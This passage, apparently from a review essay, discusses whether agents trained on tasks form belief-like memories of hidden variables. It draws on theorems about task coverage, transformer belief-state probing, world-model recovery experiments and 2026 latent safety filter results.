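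For good performance to guarantee that the agent remembers a hazard, the designer therefore has to include tasks whose best action depends on that hazard, and give them enough weight that ignoring it noticeably lowers the score. This works only if the hazard affects something the agent observes. The camera couldn't show the motor's excess heat, so the heat leaves the agent's history unchanged, and no choice of tasks can make the agent's memory record it. But none of these theorems implies that an agent will discard a variable the tasks don't test. It may keep the variable because storing it takes little memory or because the variable helps with something else.

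### What trained systems contain

Even when no theorem requires a belief-like memory, experiments can show whether training produces one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from small random processes with hidden states. A linear map from the networks' internal activations recovered the belief over the hidden states, even where the set of possible beliefs formed a fractal. The networks had not been given the hidden states or trained to output a belief. However, they only predicted symbols and did not choose actions or earn rewards. Predicting these processes well also depends on the belief, so one would expect to find it in this setting.

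Richens and colleagues tested their recovery method on a trained agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from recorded random behaviour and achieved deeper goals with more training data. It always failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes the theorem's bound useless. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agent mastered goals of greater depth $n$. This suggests that good average performance can be enough for the method to work in practice. However, the environment was small, and because it was fully visible, the experiment did not test memory.

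Nayebi cites evidence that networks trained on increasingly general tasks develop representations that are increasingly similar to one another and to recorded brain activity. This fits the prediction that shared tasks lead to shared distinctions, but this similarity doesn't show that the representations contain beliefs.

Two of the 2026 experiments on latent safety filters are more relevant to the question of untested variables. The cart-and-pole encoders that Mootz and colleagues trained without a safety readout imitated the expert as well as the other encoders did, but retained far less precise information about the cart's position. In the maze experiment, a filter using the ordinary world model's representation missed the danger from a block visible to the camera.
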